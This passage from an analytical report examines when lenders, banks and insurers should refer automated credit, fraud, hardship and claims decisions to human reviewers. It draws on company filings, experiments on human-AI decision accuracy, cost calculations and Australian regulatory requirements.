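The make-up of the team mattered more than its capacity. In one setting, the loss was 731 for a standard team and 814 for a team of analysts who relied heavily on the model's score. A team biased against older applicants had a lower loss, 712, so a bank that looked only at total loss would have preferred it. But that team wrongly rejected older applicants about five times as often as younger ones, compared with about three times for the model alone.

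Trying to match cases to individual analysts gave the mixed team losses of roughly 765 to 790, worse than random assignment. The researchers suspected that there were too few frauds in the training data to learn which analysts were good at catching them.

Alves and colleagues' 2024 method was more successful, cutting the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. They gave nine simulated analysts and a model roughly a tenth of the fraud alerts each. In one main scenario, counting a missed fraud as 1, errors cost 4.58 per 100 alerts when the model decided them all, 4.0 when the alerts were shared out at random, and 3.4 with their method. Choosing who saw which alert therefore reduced the cost by about as much as involving people did. In the scenario with the fewest alerts and the lowest cost for wrong rejections, the method was no better than random assignment.

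Under this approach, the best analyst tends to get the hardest cases and may then look worse than colleagues in a performance report. Alves and colleagues suggest also giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, which allows a fair comparison and supplies new training data.

Both studies used past decisions to learn about the analysts. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) instead presents a method that tries to learn each person's strengths as cases arrive, without exceeding anyone's long-run workload limit. That would suit a team whose members come and go, but the method has to give people some cases they may handle badly to learn what they are good at.

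### What lenders and insurers report

Company filings are better evidence of real automation rates than software vendors' marketing, but they need careful reading. Upstart reported in its filing for the second quarter of 2026 that 91% of its loans were fully automated, meaning the company needed no human involvement from the first request to final funding. For car loans and home equity lines, however, it counts only the steps up to approval.

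The 91% is a share of loans made, and only 19.7% of the people who asked for a rate ended up with a loan. The figure excludes the rest, some of whom were refused while others lost interest or gave up on the paperwork. The automation rate for all decisions could be higher or lower.

Upstart spent $52.6 million that quarter on the staff and systems that set up, verify and service loans. That is about $94 for each of the 558,014 loans it made, down from about $105 a year earlier, even though the automation rate fell from 92% to 91%. The figure includes servicing older loans, so it is not the cost of a review. The lower automation rate raised the share of loans needing a person from about 8% to 9%, which is an eighth more manual work for the same number of loans.

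Insurance claims seem harder to automate. The American insurer Lemonade reports in its annual filing, *Form 10-K* for 2025, that it automates roughly 55% of claims, although a chatbot takes the first report of 96% of them. The software refers claims that it is not authorised to settle or that raise concerns, and it chooses a claims handler by specialty, qualifications, workload and schedule. This is a working example of referral under workload limits, but the filing's description does not mention a confidence threshold.

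The 55% figure had not changed in a year. Chmiel (2026), in *ASIC Warns of "Lost Generation" Risk if Australia Falls Behind*, reported the same figure for December 2024, citing a study that ASIC published in May 2026. The study found that Australia trailed the United States, Britain and Singapore in insurance technology and small-business credit, and recommended clearer guidance on how existing obligations apply to decisions made with AI.

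Costs can fall even when the automation rate doesn't rise. Lemonade's *Shareholder Letter Q4 2025* reports that the cost of handling a pet insurance claim fell from $44 in 2021 to $14 in 2025, and attributes much of the drop to AI. The company calculated these figures itself, as averages over all pet claims. If 55% of those claims cost nothing to handle, the rest would cost about $31 each, not far from the $40 in the lender's example.

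None of these numbers measures how many automated decisions were wrong. An insurer can raise its automation rate by paying small claims without checking them, which costs it money but suits its customers, or by refusing those claims without properly assessing them.

### Costs that fall on customers

The lender's $2,000 figure for a wrong decision includes both its own losses and its customers'. Suppose the lender bears $400 of it and the customer bears $1,600. A review costs $40 and saves the lender $88 when confidence is below 0.85, but only $28 when it is between 0.85 and 0.95. A lender that counts only its own losses will therefore stop at 800 reviews a month, while one that also counts its customers' losses will do 2,000.

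| | 800 reviews | 2,000 reviews | Effect of the extra 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 234 | 150 | 84 fewer |
| Cost to the lender, including reviews | $125,600 | $140,000 | $14,400 more |
| Cost to customers | $374,400 | $240,000 | $134,400 less |

The lender would spend $14,400 a month to save its customers $134,400. It has no commercial reason to do this unless customers can claim compensation, take their business elsewhere or complain to a regulator.

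Delay is a reason to refer fewer cases. Everyone whose file goes to an officer has to wait, including the 90 in 100 applicants with confidence scores between 0.85 and 0.95 whose decisions were already right. Each review in that band saves the lender and customers a combined $100 on average, after paying for the officer. If the wait costs the average applicant more than $100, referring the whole band does more harm than good. The lender could then speed up its reviews, or refer only the applicants who would lose most from a mistake.

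Less review of fraud alerts can be better once customers' costs are counted. With the bank's lower threshold, each extra fraud caught took 26 reviews and held up 25 genuine payments. At $8 a review, that costs the bank $208. If the average fraud is $500 and the bank has to reimburse the victim, the lower threshold is profitable. But if each of the 25 delayed customers loses $20, the full cost is $708, and the higher threshold is better for the bank and its customers combined.

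If the victim bears the $500 instead, a bank that counts only its own costs won't spend $208 to prevent the fraud. It will choose the higher threshold, and may keep raising it well beyond what suits its customers.

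## How well human reviewers catch errors

The calculations so far assumed that officers get 3% of files wrong whatever the software recommends, but real reviewers are less predictable. In most experiments, people decide better with software's advice than without it, but often worse than the software alone. They miss some of its errors and overrule some of its correct outputs.

### Bankers who knew the software might discriminate

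The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would stop a discriminatory system. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people working in banking or human resources in Italy and Germany. The bankers chose which of two applicants should get a small loan, and the recruiters chose which of two to hire. Each made 12 such choices.

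The applicants were 528 members of the public who had already completed a timed addition task and played a game in which they received a loan and decided how much to repay. The researchers therefore knew how each applicant had performed, and they paid each professional according to the performance of one applicant that professional had chosen.

About a third of the professionals decided without help. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" model that used both. It favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told this group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

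People followed the two models equally often. They favoured women when they had no model, showed no gender preference with the fair model, and favoured men with the generic model. The generic model also shifted choices against Italians.

People often went against the models' grades, however. Even when a model graded one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following either model, and those who had a model earned no more than those who didn't. Their choices still reflected some of the models' discrimination, even though they rejected much of the useful advice.

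The stakes were only a few euros. The researchers also trained the models on the same applicants the professionals later judged, so the advice may have been better than a bank could expect from its own software.

### Lending with real money

Human judgement looks better in field experiments, at least for borrowers about whom the software knows little. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) studied 428 firms that supply goods to other businesses on credit. The firms used a credit platform that scored their customers and recommended a credit limit for each. The researchers gave half of the firms a slider to adjust the recommended limit using their own expertise and private information.

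Over the next two months, late payments fell 13% more among firms with the slider. The improvement came mainly from private companies with no social media accounts, about which a supplier may well have information that the model lacks. The slider made late payment worse among customers that several suppliers were competing for. Those suppliers may have knowingly accepted the risk, because orders also grew much faster in the slider group.

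Firms without the slider could still depart from the recommendations, so the experiment measured the effect of extra discretion rather than the effect of having a human reviewer. Costello served on the platform's advisory board.

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) compared human underwriters with an automated system at a large American car lender. The lender randomly assigned about two million applications to one or the other and made about 140,000 loans. The software's loans were 10.2% more profitable, and their default rate was 1.6 percentage points lower, a reduction of 6.8%. Their interest rates were also 0.44 percentage points higher, which probably explains some of the extra profit.

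According to the later journal version of *Rise of the Machines*, people did about as well as the software on simple, low-risk loans but worse on risky and complex ones. This is a concern for lenders that refer their hardest files to people. But the underwriters in the study worked in place of the software, while an officer reviewing a referred file can also use the software's output.

Part of the gap came from incentives. The lender had stricter rules for high-risk borrowers whose loan exceeded 125% of the car's value, and human underwriters approved an unusual number of risky loans just below 125%. After three years, the software's loans in that range had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters' loans. The researchers suggest that the underwriters wanted to win business from car dealers, who could take a loan to another lender.

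The process at one Chinese small-business lender more closely matches human review. The lender automated all its decisions in 2021, then brought loan officers back in mid-2023 as competition grew and a new cap on interest rates made risky loans harder to price. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The officers saw the software's recommendation, interviewed the borrower for about half an hour and made the final decision. They overrode a recommendation to refuse in 61% of these loans.

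The officers' decisions earned an average of 13,153 yuan per loan, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan under the software's recommendations. But their changes reduced the profit on about 43% of the loans. The estimate assumes that borrowers would have defaulted just as often under the software's terms, so it may understate the benefit of refusing the loans the software would have refused.

Loan officers added more value when their notes recorded facts the software lacked, such as a family's willingness to help with repayments or the reason for a lawsuit. They added less when the borrower came from the officer's hometown, or when the officer had fallen behind colleagues in loans approved.

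In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), bankers at a large German savings bank had the final say over investment advice from software. Their changes to the advice made little difference to its average quality.

### Better than people, worse than the best alternative

The results of these experiments differ partly because the experiments make different comparisons. A lender may want to know whether officers do better with software than without it. A lender that could automate the decision also needs to know whether officers with software do better than software alone.

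*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reported differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average performances divided by their standard deviation. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever performed better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

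Whether people and AI did better together depended heavily on which was better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, the two together did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one experiment, people spotted 55% of fake hotel reviews correctly, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In another with the same design, people identified 81% of birds correctly, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

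In nearly all of these experiments, a person made the final decision on every case. The results are therefore stronger evidence against having people review every case than against referring only exceptions to them.

The experiments dated from 2020 to mid-2023 and mostly used older kinds of AI. The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better on average than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons also tested the AI by itself, and in those, people with AI again did worse on average than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). The agents may have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand.

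Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, dispute the pessimistic reading. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned whether their answers were right. A typical participant did about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback. Where people received both feedback and explanations of the AI's output, the human–AI combination tended to outperform the better of the human or the AI alone (g = 0.3). With explanations but no feedback, it did worse (g = −0.31).

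The positive figure comes from 24 comparisons, and its plausible range is −0.18 to 0.48. None of the experiments varied feedback directly, so something else about them may explain the difference. The objection still matters for lenders, whose officers work for years and could learn from their mistakes. But officers find out slowly how approved loans turn out, and they never find out how refused applicants would have done. Unless the lender gives them feedback in some other way, they are in much the same position as the participants who got none.

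### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias can lead reviewers to take a wrong action or fail to take a necessary one. An officer may refuse a sound applicant because the screen shows "decline", even though the payslips support approval, or accept a forged payslip because the software raised no warning.

Experienced staff don't always defer to software. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised field experiment in college admissions in which arbitrary changes in an algorithm's predictions barely affected the experts' decisions. This protects applicants from faulty predictions but also suggests that good predictions may have little effect.

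Errors are harder to catch when they are rare. An officer who reads 16 files a day, from a group in which the software is wrong 0.5% of the time, will on average meet one error every 12 or 13 working days, and careful reading on the other days changes nothing. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* sets out a formal model in which people make less effort as AI improves, so a more accurate system can produce a worse combined result. To test the model, Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters to review 44 résumés. According to Yang and colleagues' summary, recruiters who trusted a high-performing AI too much did worse at screening.

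Time pressure encourages officers to agree with a recommendation, because confirming it is usually faster than rejecting it. If confirming takes 20 seconds and an override needs ten minutes of notes, an officer could confirm 30 recommendations in the time it takes to override one. Fatigue also matters. At the Chinese lender, Chen and colleagues found that officers added less value during peak hours and on working days around national holidays.

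An officer who sees the software's "decline" before opening the file may look for reasons to decline, and so repeat the software's mistake. A judgement made independently of the software is more useful because people and software tend to make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Combining human and AI diagnoses gave more accurate results than either doctors or AI systems alone, because their errors partly cancelled out.

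Explanations help only if the reviewer can check them. An officer with the payslip open can check "income too low" and may notice that the software read a fortnightly salary as a monthly one. The name of an obscure scorecard variable gives the officer nothing to check. In a 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from explanations on average. The bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment saw how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade but still failed to prevent discrimination.

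Two loan experiments had better results. Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?* (2025) found that evaluators at an Asian microloan company made better decisions, with less gender bias, when they had both plenty of information about the applicant and an explanation from the software. Wang, Zhang and Lu's *The Power of Disagreement* (2025) found that people and an algorithm together outperformed either alone, and that people overruled the algorithm most successfully when its reasons contradicted each other. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu said that seeing the algorithm's reasons made evaluators better at choosing when to disagree with it, without making them disagree much more often. They prevented some wrongful refusals without a significant rise in risky approvals.

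Reviewers also benefit from good confidence scores. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AI systems that were each correct 66% of the time. People were more likely to beat both the AI's accuracy and their own unaided accuracy when the AI's confidence scores better distinguished its correct answers from its wrong ones.

New facts may help a lender's officers more than a better display of the facts they already have. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but information about the patient's context did.

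### Overruling the software when it is right

Lu also warned that too much disagreement made loan decisions worse. Let w be the share of outputs that are wrong, h the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of right outputs that the reviewer overturns. For a yes-or-no decision, review reduces the number of errors only if

*w × h > (1 − w) × f*

Suppose a reviewer corrects 80% of wrong outputs and overturns 2% of right ones. The effect on 1,000 files depends on how often the software is wrong:

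| Software's error rate | Errors corrected | Errors added | Change in total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 200 | 15 | 185 fewer |
| 10% | 80 | 18 | 62 fewer |
| 3% | 24 | 19 | 5 fewer |
| 0.5% | 4 | 20 | 16 more |

This reviewer does more harm than good when the software is wrong less than about 2.4% of the time. A more suspicious reviewer, who corrected 90% of wrong outputs but overturned 5% of right ones, would do more harm than good even at an error rate of 5%. Telling staff to challenge the software more often can therefore increase errors, unless they learn which outputs to challenge.

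Reviewers can overturn outputs because of their own preferences. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, Germans said they preferred German applicants and Italians said they preferred Italian ones. The professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices just as much with a model as without one. A bank could therefore remove nationality from its model and still get biased decisions from the staff who review the model's outputs.

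Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the participants afterwards. The interviewees saw their role as representing their employer, and put the company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. An officer who notices that the software treats a group unfairly may therefore say nothing if the bank seems satisfied with the results.

### Can a reviewer make a bad system look acceptable?

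In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. Green examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee algorithms. The policies assume that reviewers can recognise and correct bad outputs, but Green concludes from the research that people mostly cannot. The requirement then protects few people but makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed system. It also shifts blame from the people who chose the system to the front-line employee who signed off on its output.

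Green wrote about governments, but the argument also applies to banks. Suppose software that assesses hardship requests refuses 1,000 of them, 100 wrongly. The bank's board won't accept the system without review, so management adds an officer who must approve each refusal, and the board agrees. If the officer catches ten of the errors, customers still receive 90 wrongful refusals, and the board has accepted almost the same system it would have rejected without the officer.

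A reviewer can also change how customers respond. Yang and colleagues gave the German bank's customers investment advice from either software alone or software and a banker together. Customers followed the advice more closely when a banker was involved, especially for riskier investments. A further experiment suggested that this was mainly because they felt more emotional trust, not because they thought the advice was better. The customers gained because the advice was good, but a banker's involvement could also make bad advice more persuasive.

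The best reply to Green is that removing the reviewer may leave the same software to decide alone. The bank's officer prevented ten wrongful refusals, and the lending experiments suggest that officers with more information, enough time and suitable incentives could prevent more. A customer in hardship may also need someone who can listen to an explanation and change the outcome, and better software might not provide that.

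This is a good reason to keep reviewers, but it doesn't answer Green's complaint about relying on them without evidence. Green wants agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that it is suitable and that research supports the proposed oversight. An article in The Parliament Magazine called for the EU's AI Act to require tests of human oversight. It was written by researchers who had run an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked. For the bank, such a test would mean showing the board the 90 wrongful refusals that remained, as well as the procedure for approving refusals.

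### Three teams with the same override rate

The officer who spent 20 seconds on each refusal had an override rate of 2%, which says little by itself. Here are three hypothetical teams with the same rate, each of which reviewed 1,000 recommendations and overrode 20:

| Team | Wrong recommendations | Overrides | Overrides that were right | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
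| B | 100 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| C | 20 | 20 | 2 | 36 |

Team A has a good model and found every error, while Team B has a poor model and missed four in five errors. Team C has the same model as Team A but missed 18 errors and introduced 18 new ones, so its customers would have been better off without review.

Checking whether the overrides were right would expose Team C, but Teams A and B would both score 100%. To tell those two apart, a senior officer has to recheck a sample of accepted cases as well as overrides, without knowing which are which.

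### Testing the reviewers

A firm can find out what its reviewers add by having them record one decision before they see the software's output and a final decision afterwards. Suppose a lender's officers do this for 400 files whose correct outcomes the lender has established separately. Their first decisions differ from the software's on 60 files, and the officers are right about 25 of these and the software about 35. After seeing the output, the officers change their minds on 15 of the 25 files they had right and 25 of the 35 they had wrong.

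The officers' final decisions were right on 35 of the 60 files, including 10 that they had right at first and kept, and 25 that they corrected. They improved on their first attempt, which was right on 25 files, but did no better than the software. The lender can also see that this was because the officers gave up 15 of their 25 correct first decisions. If they had kept 20 of them, they would have beaten the software by ten files.

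The officers' first decisions can also show whether they have information that is missing from the software's risk score. They do if their decisions help predict which applicants with the same score will default. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) offers a framework and software for this kind of analysis.

Another test is to put known errors into the queue. A lender could take copies of 50 closed files, change a salary or attach the wrong recommendation in each, and mix them into a month's 2,000 reviews. It must keep the resulting decisions from reaching customers. If officers catch 35 of the 50, their catch rate is 70%, with a 95% interval from about 56% to 81%. If they also corrected 140 real errors that month, the software probably made about 200, of which officers missed about 60.

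That estimate is accurate only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. A salary with an extra zero, for example, is too easy. Planted errors may also make officers more alert than usual, in which case the test overstates how well they catch errors in ordinary review. The lender could plant errors all year round to keep officers alert. It should also plant some unusual files with correct recommendations, to see how often officers overturn them.

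With planted errors, the firm also knows the right answer immediately and can tell the officer the same day. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed complained that they lacked feedback on their own decisions and the AI's, and they wanted more guidance on when to override the AI.

Time per case is easy to record and helps identify reviews that were too short to have been done properly. It is less useful for showing that the others were good, since an officer can leave a file open without reading it. A firm learns more by comparing the time officers spent on planted errors they caught with the time they spent on those they missed. If officers catch 80% of planted errors when they spend at least ten minutes and 30% when they spend less than five, the firm has some evidence for a workload limit, though the files read quickly may also have contained subtler errors.

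Giving the same files to two officers tests their consistency. Simple agreement can mislead when overrides are rare. Suppose two officers review the same 1,000 files and each overrides 20, but only two of those are the same files. They agree on 964 files, or 96.4%. Two officers who each picked 20 files at random would agree on about 96.1%. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

*κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

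The officers' agreement here is about 0.08, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They agree that most files need no change, but they rarely agree on which files do, so an applicant's chance of a correction depends largely on who opens the file. Perfect agreement would not prove that the officers were careful, because two people who always accept the recommendation also agree every time. The lender should therefore run this test before the officers see the software's output.

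## When confidence is the wrong ground for referral

There is a good argument for referring cases on confidence alone. Officers' time is limited, so a lender should spend it on the decisions most likely to be wrong, and the confidence score estimates that likelihood. A single threshold applies the same standard to every customer, and an auditor can check whether staff followed it. Other grounds, such as vulnerability, are vaguer and harder to apply consistently.

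The argument assumes that most errors have low confidence scores, that a score means the same for every group of customers, and that errors are about equally serious. It also assumes that the model has the relevant facts and that a customer who gets a wrong decision can still reach a person. A lender can partly allow for differences in seriousness by setting a different threshold for each kind of decision, as Chow's rule does, but it is harder to correct for failures of the other assumptions.

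### Confident errors

The hypothetical lender with 10,000 applications a month refers every case with confidence below 0.95, but 90 of the system's 410 wrong decisions are above that line. *FALCON-Discover* (Cenacchi, Cao and Yang, 2026) counted similar errors, those that models made with at least 90% confidence, in seven public datasets. Like loan records, these datasets consist of rows of facts with a yes-or-no answer. On three of them, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about one percentage point or less, yet the models made roughly 100 to 270 confident errors in each test.

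Their method ranks cases by confidence together with other signals, such as whether similar past cases had the same answer and how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. On those three datasets, reviewing the top 20% of cases caught 67% to 74% of the confident errors, compared with 11% to 31% for the best existing method. It did less well on the other four, and worse than existing methods on two of them.

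The extra signals may not explain this result, however. On the same three datasets, a version that used only measures of confidence caught an average of 80% of the confident errors, compared with 72% for the full version. Many of these errors were probably just above the 90% line, where the method had learned to flag cases. A lender might therefore get much of the benefit by checking more cases just above its threshold.

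*Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) notes that classifiers can be overconfident about inputs unlike those they were trained on. But *AdapTable* (2024) found that models tended to be underconfident on several tabular datasets, including one on home-equity credit. A lender can't assume that its model will be overconfident or underconfident about unfamiliar cases, so it needs a separate test of familiarity, such as counting how many past applicants resemble the new one.

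Even familiar-looking applicants can become riskier. In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) trained models on 2013 loans from LendingClub, an American online lender, and tested them on its 2016 loans. The default rate had risen from 15.6% to 23.3%. The models still ranked borrowers about as well as before, but their estimates were off by 7 to 8 percentage points on average. If the odds of default rose by the same proportion for everyone, an applicant scored at just under 3% would have a true risk of nearly 5%, and the hypothetical lender would approve that applicant without review.

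A single adjustment removed most of the error, but it used the 2016 default rate, which a lender would not know until later. The researchers could not tell whether borrowers had changed or the mix of loans kept in the dataset had.

### When referral widens the gap between groups

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested how accuracy changes for different groups when a model declines its least confident cases. It used five image and text datasets in which models tend to rely on a misleading clue, such as a person's gender when judging hair colour. Average accuracy rose on all five, but the groups did not benefit equally. On MultiNLI, a test of how one sentence relates to another, declining half the cases raised accuracy from 77% to 95% for the second-worst group and from 65% to 75% for the worst, widening the gap between them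 from 12 percentage points to 20. On photographs of celebrities, the worst group's accuracy fell as the model declined more cases.

Suppose a model decides 100 cases in each of two groups, and a confidence threshold sends 30 from each group to a person. In each group, the model was right on 15 of those 30 and wrong on the other 15. If it was originally right on 80 cases in the first group and 40 in the second, its accuracy on the remaining cases rises from 80% to 93% (65 of 70) in the first and falls from 40% to 36% (25 of 70) in the second. Jones and colleagues found that the groups where the model was least accurate had a disproportionate number of confident errors, which a threshold does not send for review.

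The gap between groups can widen even when a model is right more than half the time, as most models a bank would use are. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of models that predicted who earned a high income from facts such as education and occupation. When one model declined to decide the 20% of cases it was least confident about, its accuracy rose from 78% to 83%. But it missed a smaller share of high earners only among white men, and a larger share in other groups. The difference in this error rate between white men and black women reached 40 percentage points, wider than with no referral. If a lender used such a model to check stated incomes, then among the cases nobody reviewed, it would wrongly doubt a far larger share of high-earning black women than of high-earning white men.

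A confidence threshold can also refer too many applicants from groups with little data. *Credit Scores* (2024) found that conventional scores worked less well for low-income, young and minority consumers, who were more likely to have short or narrow credit histories. In *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues argue that a threshold on uncertainty will send more applicants from under-represented groups to a person. Those applicants wait longer, and their result depends more on which officer they get. Under the UK's Equality Act, this could be unlawful indirect discrimination unless the lender can justify it. Sargeant and colleagues add that an officer has no better access than the model to whether a borrower will eventually default.

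The same group can have more members waiting for an officer and more errors in the automated decisions about the rest. A lender therefore needs to measure the referral rate, the waiting time and the error rate of automated decisions separately for each group.

Two remedies have worked in experiments. Jones and colleagues first trained their models to be about equally accurate for every group. Declining cases then helped all groups at similar rates. This requires knowing the group of each person in the training data, which a lender may not know. Lenders and colleagues also declined predictions that looked unfair when they compared each person with similar people from other groups. This halved the 40-point gap, though accuracy was 80% instead of 83%.

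### Customers who fail a check or give up

The overseas-built identity checks in Report 798 show how a group can lose out even when a person reviews the model's rejections.

Suppose such a check wrongly fails 10 of 1,000 genuine customers in one group and 80 of 1,000 in another. The bank sends all 90 to an employee who would pass every one of them, but about a third from each group give up when they learn they have to wait. The bank loses 3 customers from the first group and 27 from the second. Everyone who stayed got the right result, so a report on completed checks shows no errors.

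Confidence thresholds also miss customers who abandon a transaction, such as someone who closes the page when an online hardship form ends with "not eligible". Changing the threshold won't help, because the customer has already left. Only 10 of the 23 licensees had documented requirements or principles on telling consumers about AI. ASIC noted that people who don't know a firm used AI are less likely to raise AI-related problems through the firm's complaints process.

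Firms can reduce this harm by counting everyone who starts an application, comparing drop-out rates between groups, and letting applicants deal with a person as soon as the software refuses them. Very few licensees in the review raised the risk of algorithmic bias without prompting, and one said it did not test for bias.

### Complaints

A customer who complains may know that the bank's records are wrong, but a model that uses those records will repeat the mistake. Suppose a bank mixes up two customers with the same name and refuses one a loan because the other defaulted. The data look complete and ordinary, and the model's confidence is 0.99. An employee who hears the complaint can compare dates of birth, correct the file and reverse the refusal.

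Regulatory Guide 271, ASIC's guide to internal dispute resolution, has applied since October 2021. It defines a complaint as an expression of dissatisfaction to or about a firm "where a response or resolution is explicitly or implicitly expected or legally required", as Mondaq quotes it. The customer does not have to use the word "complaint" or know that software was involved. Someone who types "I've already sent you that payslip twice" into a chat window has probably made a complaint. If software files the message as a document query, the bank may not know that a complaint deadline applies and may miss it.

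ASIC's *Regulation Impact Statement* (2020) reduced the deadline for most complaints from 45 to 30 calendar days. Most firms with retail customers must also belong to the Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA), an external body that can consider disputes the firm has not resolved. The deadline gets the customer an answer, but the complaint achieves nothing if the same software produces that answer from the same records. A person with authority to change the outcome should therefore handle any complaint about an automated decision, however high the system's confidence was.

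The number of complaints may make this difficult. In a June 2026 discussion published by ASIC (2026), Simon Birmingham, head of the Australian Banking Association, said AFCA was receiving more complaints generated with AI. Software could group duplicates and summarise long letters, giving staff more time to make decisions.

### Scams

A customer sends $40,000 to a new account from their usual phone and passes every security check. The fraud model correctly identifies, with high confidence, that the customer made the payment. But it has no data on the call in which someone claiming to be from the bank told the customer to move the money to keep it safe.

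An employee who rings the customer can ask who suggested the payment and whether anyone told them to keep it secret. Software can ask the same questions, but scammers coach their victims to give reassuring answers. The employee may notice hesitation or a second voice in the room, and can change the questions in response. This won't work every time, because some victims trust the scammer more than the bank. The employee also needs the power to hold the payment or, if it has gone, to contact the receiving bank immediately.

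The complaint rules are too slow for scams. A customer who thinks the bank should have stopped a scam can complain and receive an answer within 30 days, but the money may be unrecoverable within hours. The Scams Prevention Framework will place duties on banks and other industries, but it had not started as of June 2026. ASIC is suing HSBC Australia, alleging that the bank failed to put proper protections in place when it knew a significant scam was affecting its customers. The court had not ruled as of June 2026.

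### Financial hardship

A lender's software can detect that a borrower has missed two repayments, but it may have no record that the borrower starts a new job in three weeks, or has left a violent partner who still controls the joint account. An employee who learns this can choose suitable help, such as reduced repayments until the first payday or a safe way to contact the borrower.

Under section 72 of the National Credit Code, a customer gives a hardship notice by telling the lender that they can't meet their obligations. The lender must consider whether to vary the contract and tell the customer its decision, as Bright Law's *ASIC financial hardship report* explains. It does not have to agree to a change. Bright Law's *ASIC releases final updated requirements for complaints handling* gives a time limit of 21 calendar days for complaints involving hardship notices. A lender that needs more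 information must ask for it within that period. As with responsible lending, the lender holds the duty and may use software to carry it out.

Lenders have often failed at more basic tasks. ASIC's *REP 783 Hardship, hard to get help* (2024) reviewed ten large home lenders and found that they made it hard to give hardship notices, communicated poorly and often gave vulnerable customers too little support. Practices had improved by September 2025, though Regulation Tomorrow's *ASIC urges ongoing customer focus following welcome improvements in hardship support* (2025) reports that some lenders progressed more slowly.

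In September 2023 ASIC sued Westpac, alleging that it had failed to respond on time to 229 hardship notices that customers submitted through its online system between 2015 and 2022. Some customers faced debt collection while they waited, according to *Hardship and financial difficulty*, a summary of ASIC's actions. A confidence threshold would not have prevented this, because there is no output to score if nobody processes the notice. The lender needs an alarm that sends any unanswered notice to a person well before the 21-day deadline.

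In the June discussion that ASIC published, ASIC chair Sarah Court said that lenders sometimes object when ASIC picks out a few hundred failures from a large number of requests. She answered that each failure can be "very catastrophic" for the customer. That is a strong reason to prevent failures, but it doesn't establish that human review of every request would prevent them.

### 500 hardship requests at 0.99 confidence

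Suppose the hypothetical lender's software has decided 500 hardship requests, each with a confidence of 0.99. Officers could review them all for $40 each, or $20,000 in total. If the earlier error rates apply, the software gets 2.5 of the 500 wrong on average, and officers would get 15 wrong, so review would add 12.5 errors. If each error costs $20,000, the extra errors would cost $250,000 on top of the cost of review, so high stakes alone weaken the case for review.

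Review may still be worthwhile if officers can learn facts that the model lacks. Suppose the lender measured its 0.5% error rate by having experienced assessors read the same forms. That rate leaves out mistakes caused by important facts missing from the form. Officers who phoned all 500 customers would have to correct at least 12.5 such mistakes, or one in 40 cases, to offset their own extra errors. The lender could test this by phoning a random 200 customers and checking whether the new facts change the right answer for more than about five. But if the lender measured the error rate against the customers' full circumstances, the 0.5% already includes these mistakes, so this reason for review doesn't apply.

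Review can be justified when one kind of error does much more harm than the other. Suppose the software approved 400 requests and refused 100, and one of the refusals was wrong. A wrongful refusal costs $20,000, because the customer may lose a home, while a wrongful approval costs $500. Reviewing only the refusals costs $4,000. Officers will very probably reverse the wrongful refusal, but they will also approve about three people who did not qualify, at a cost of about $1,500. The number of errors rises from one to about three, but the lender and its customers are about $14,000 better off in total. Reviewing the 400 approvals as well would cost another $16,000, and officers would wrongly refuse about 12 people.

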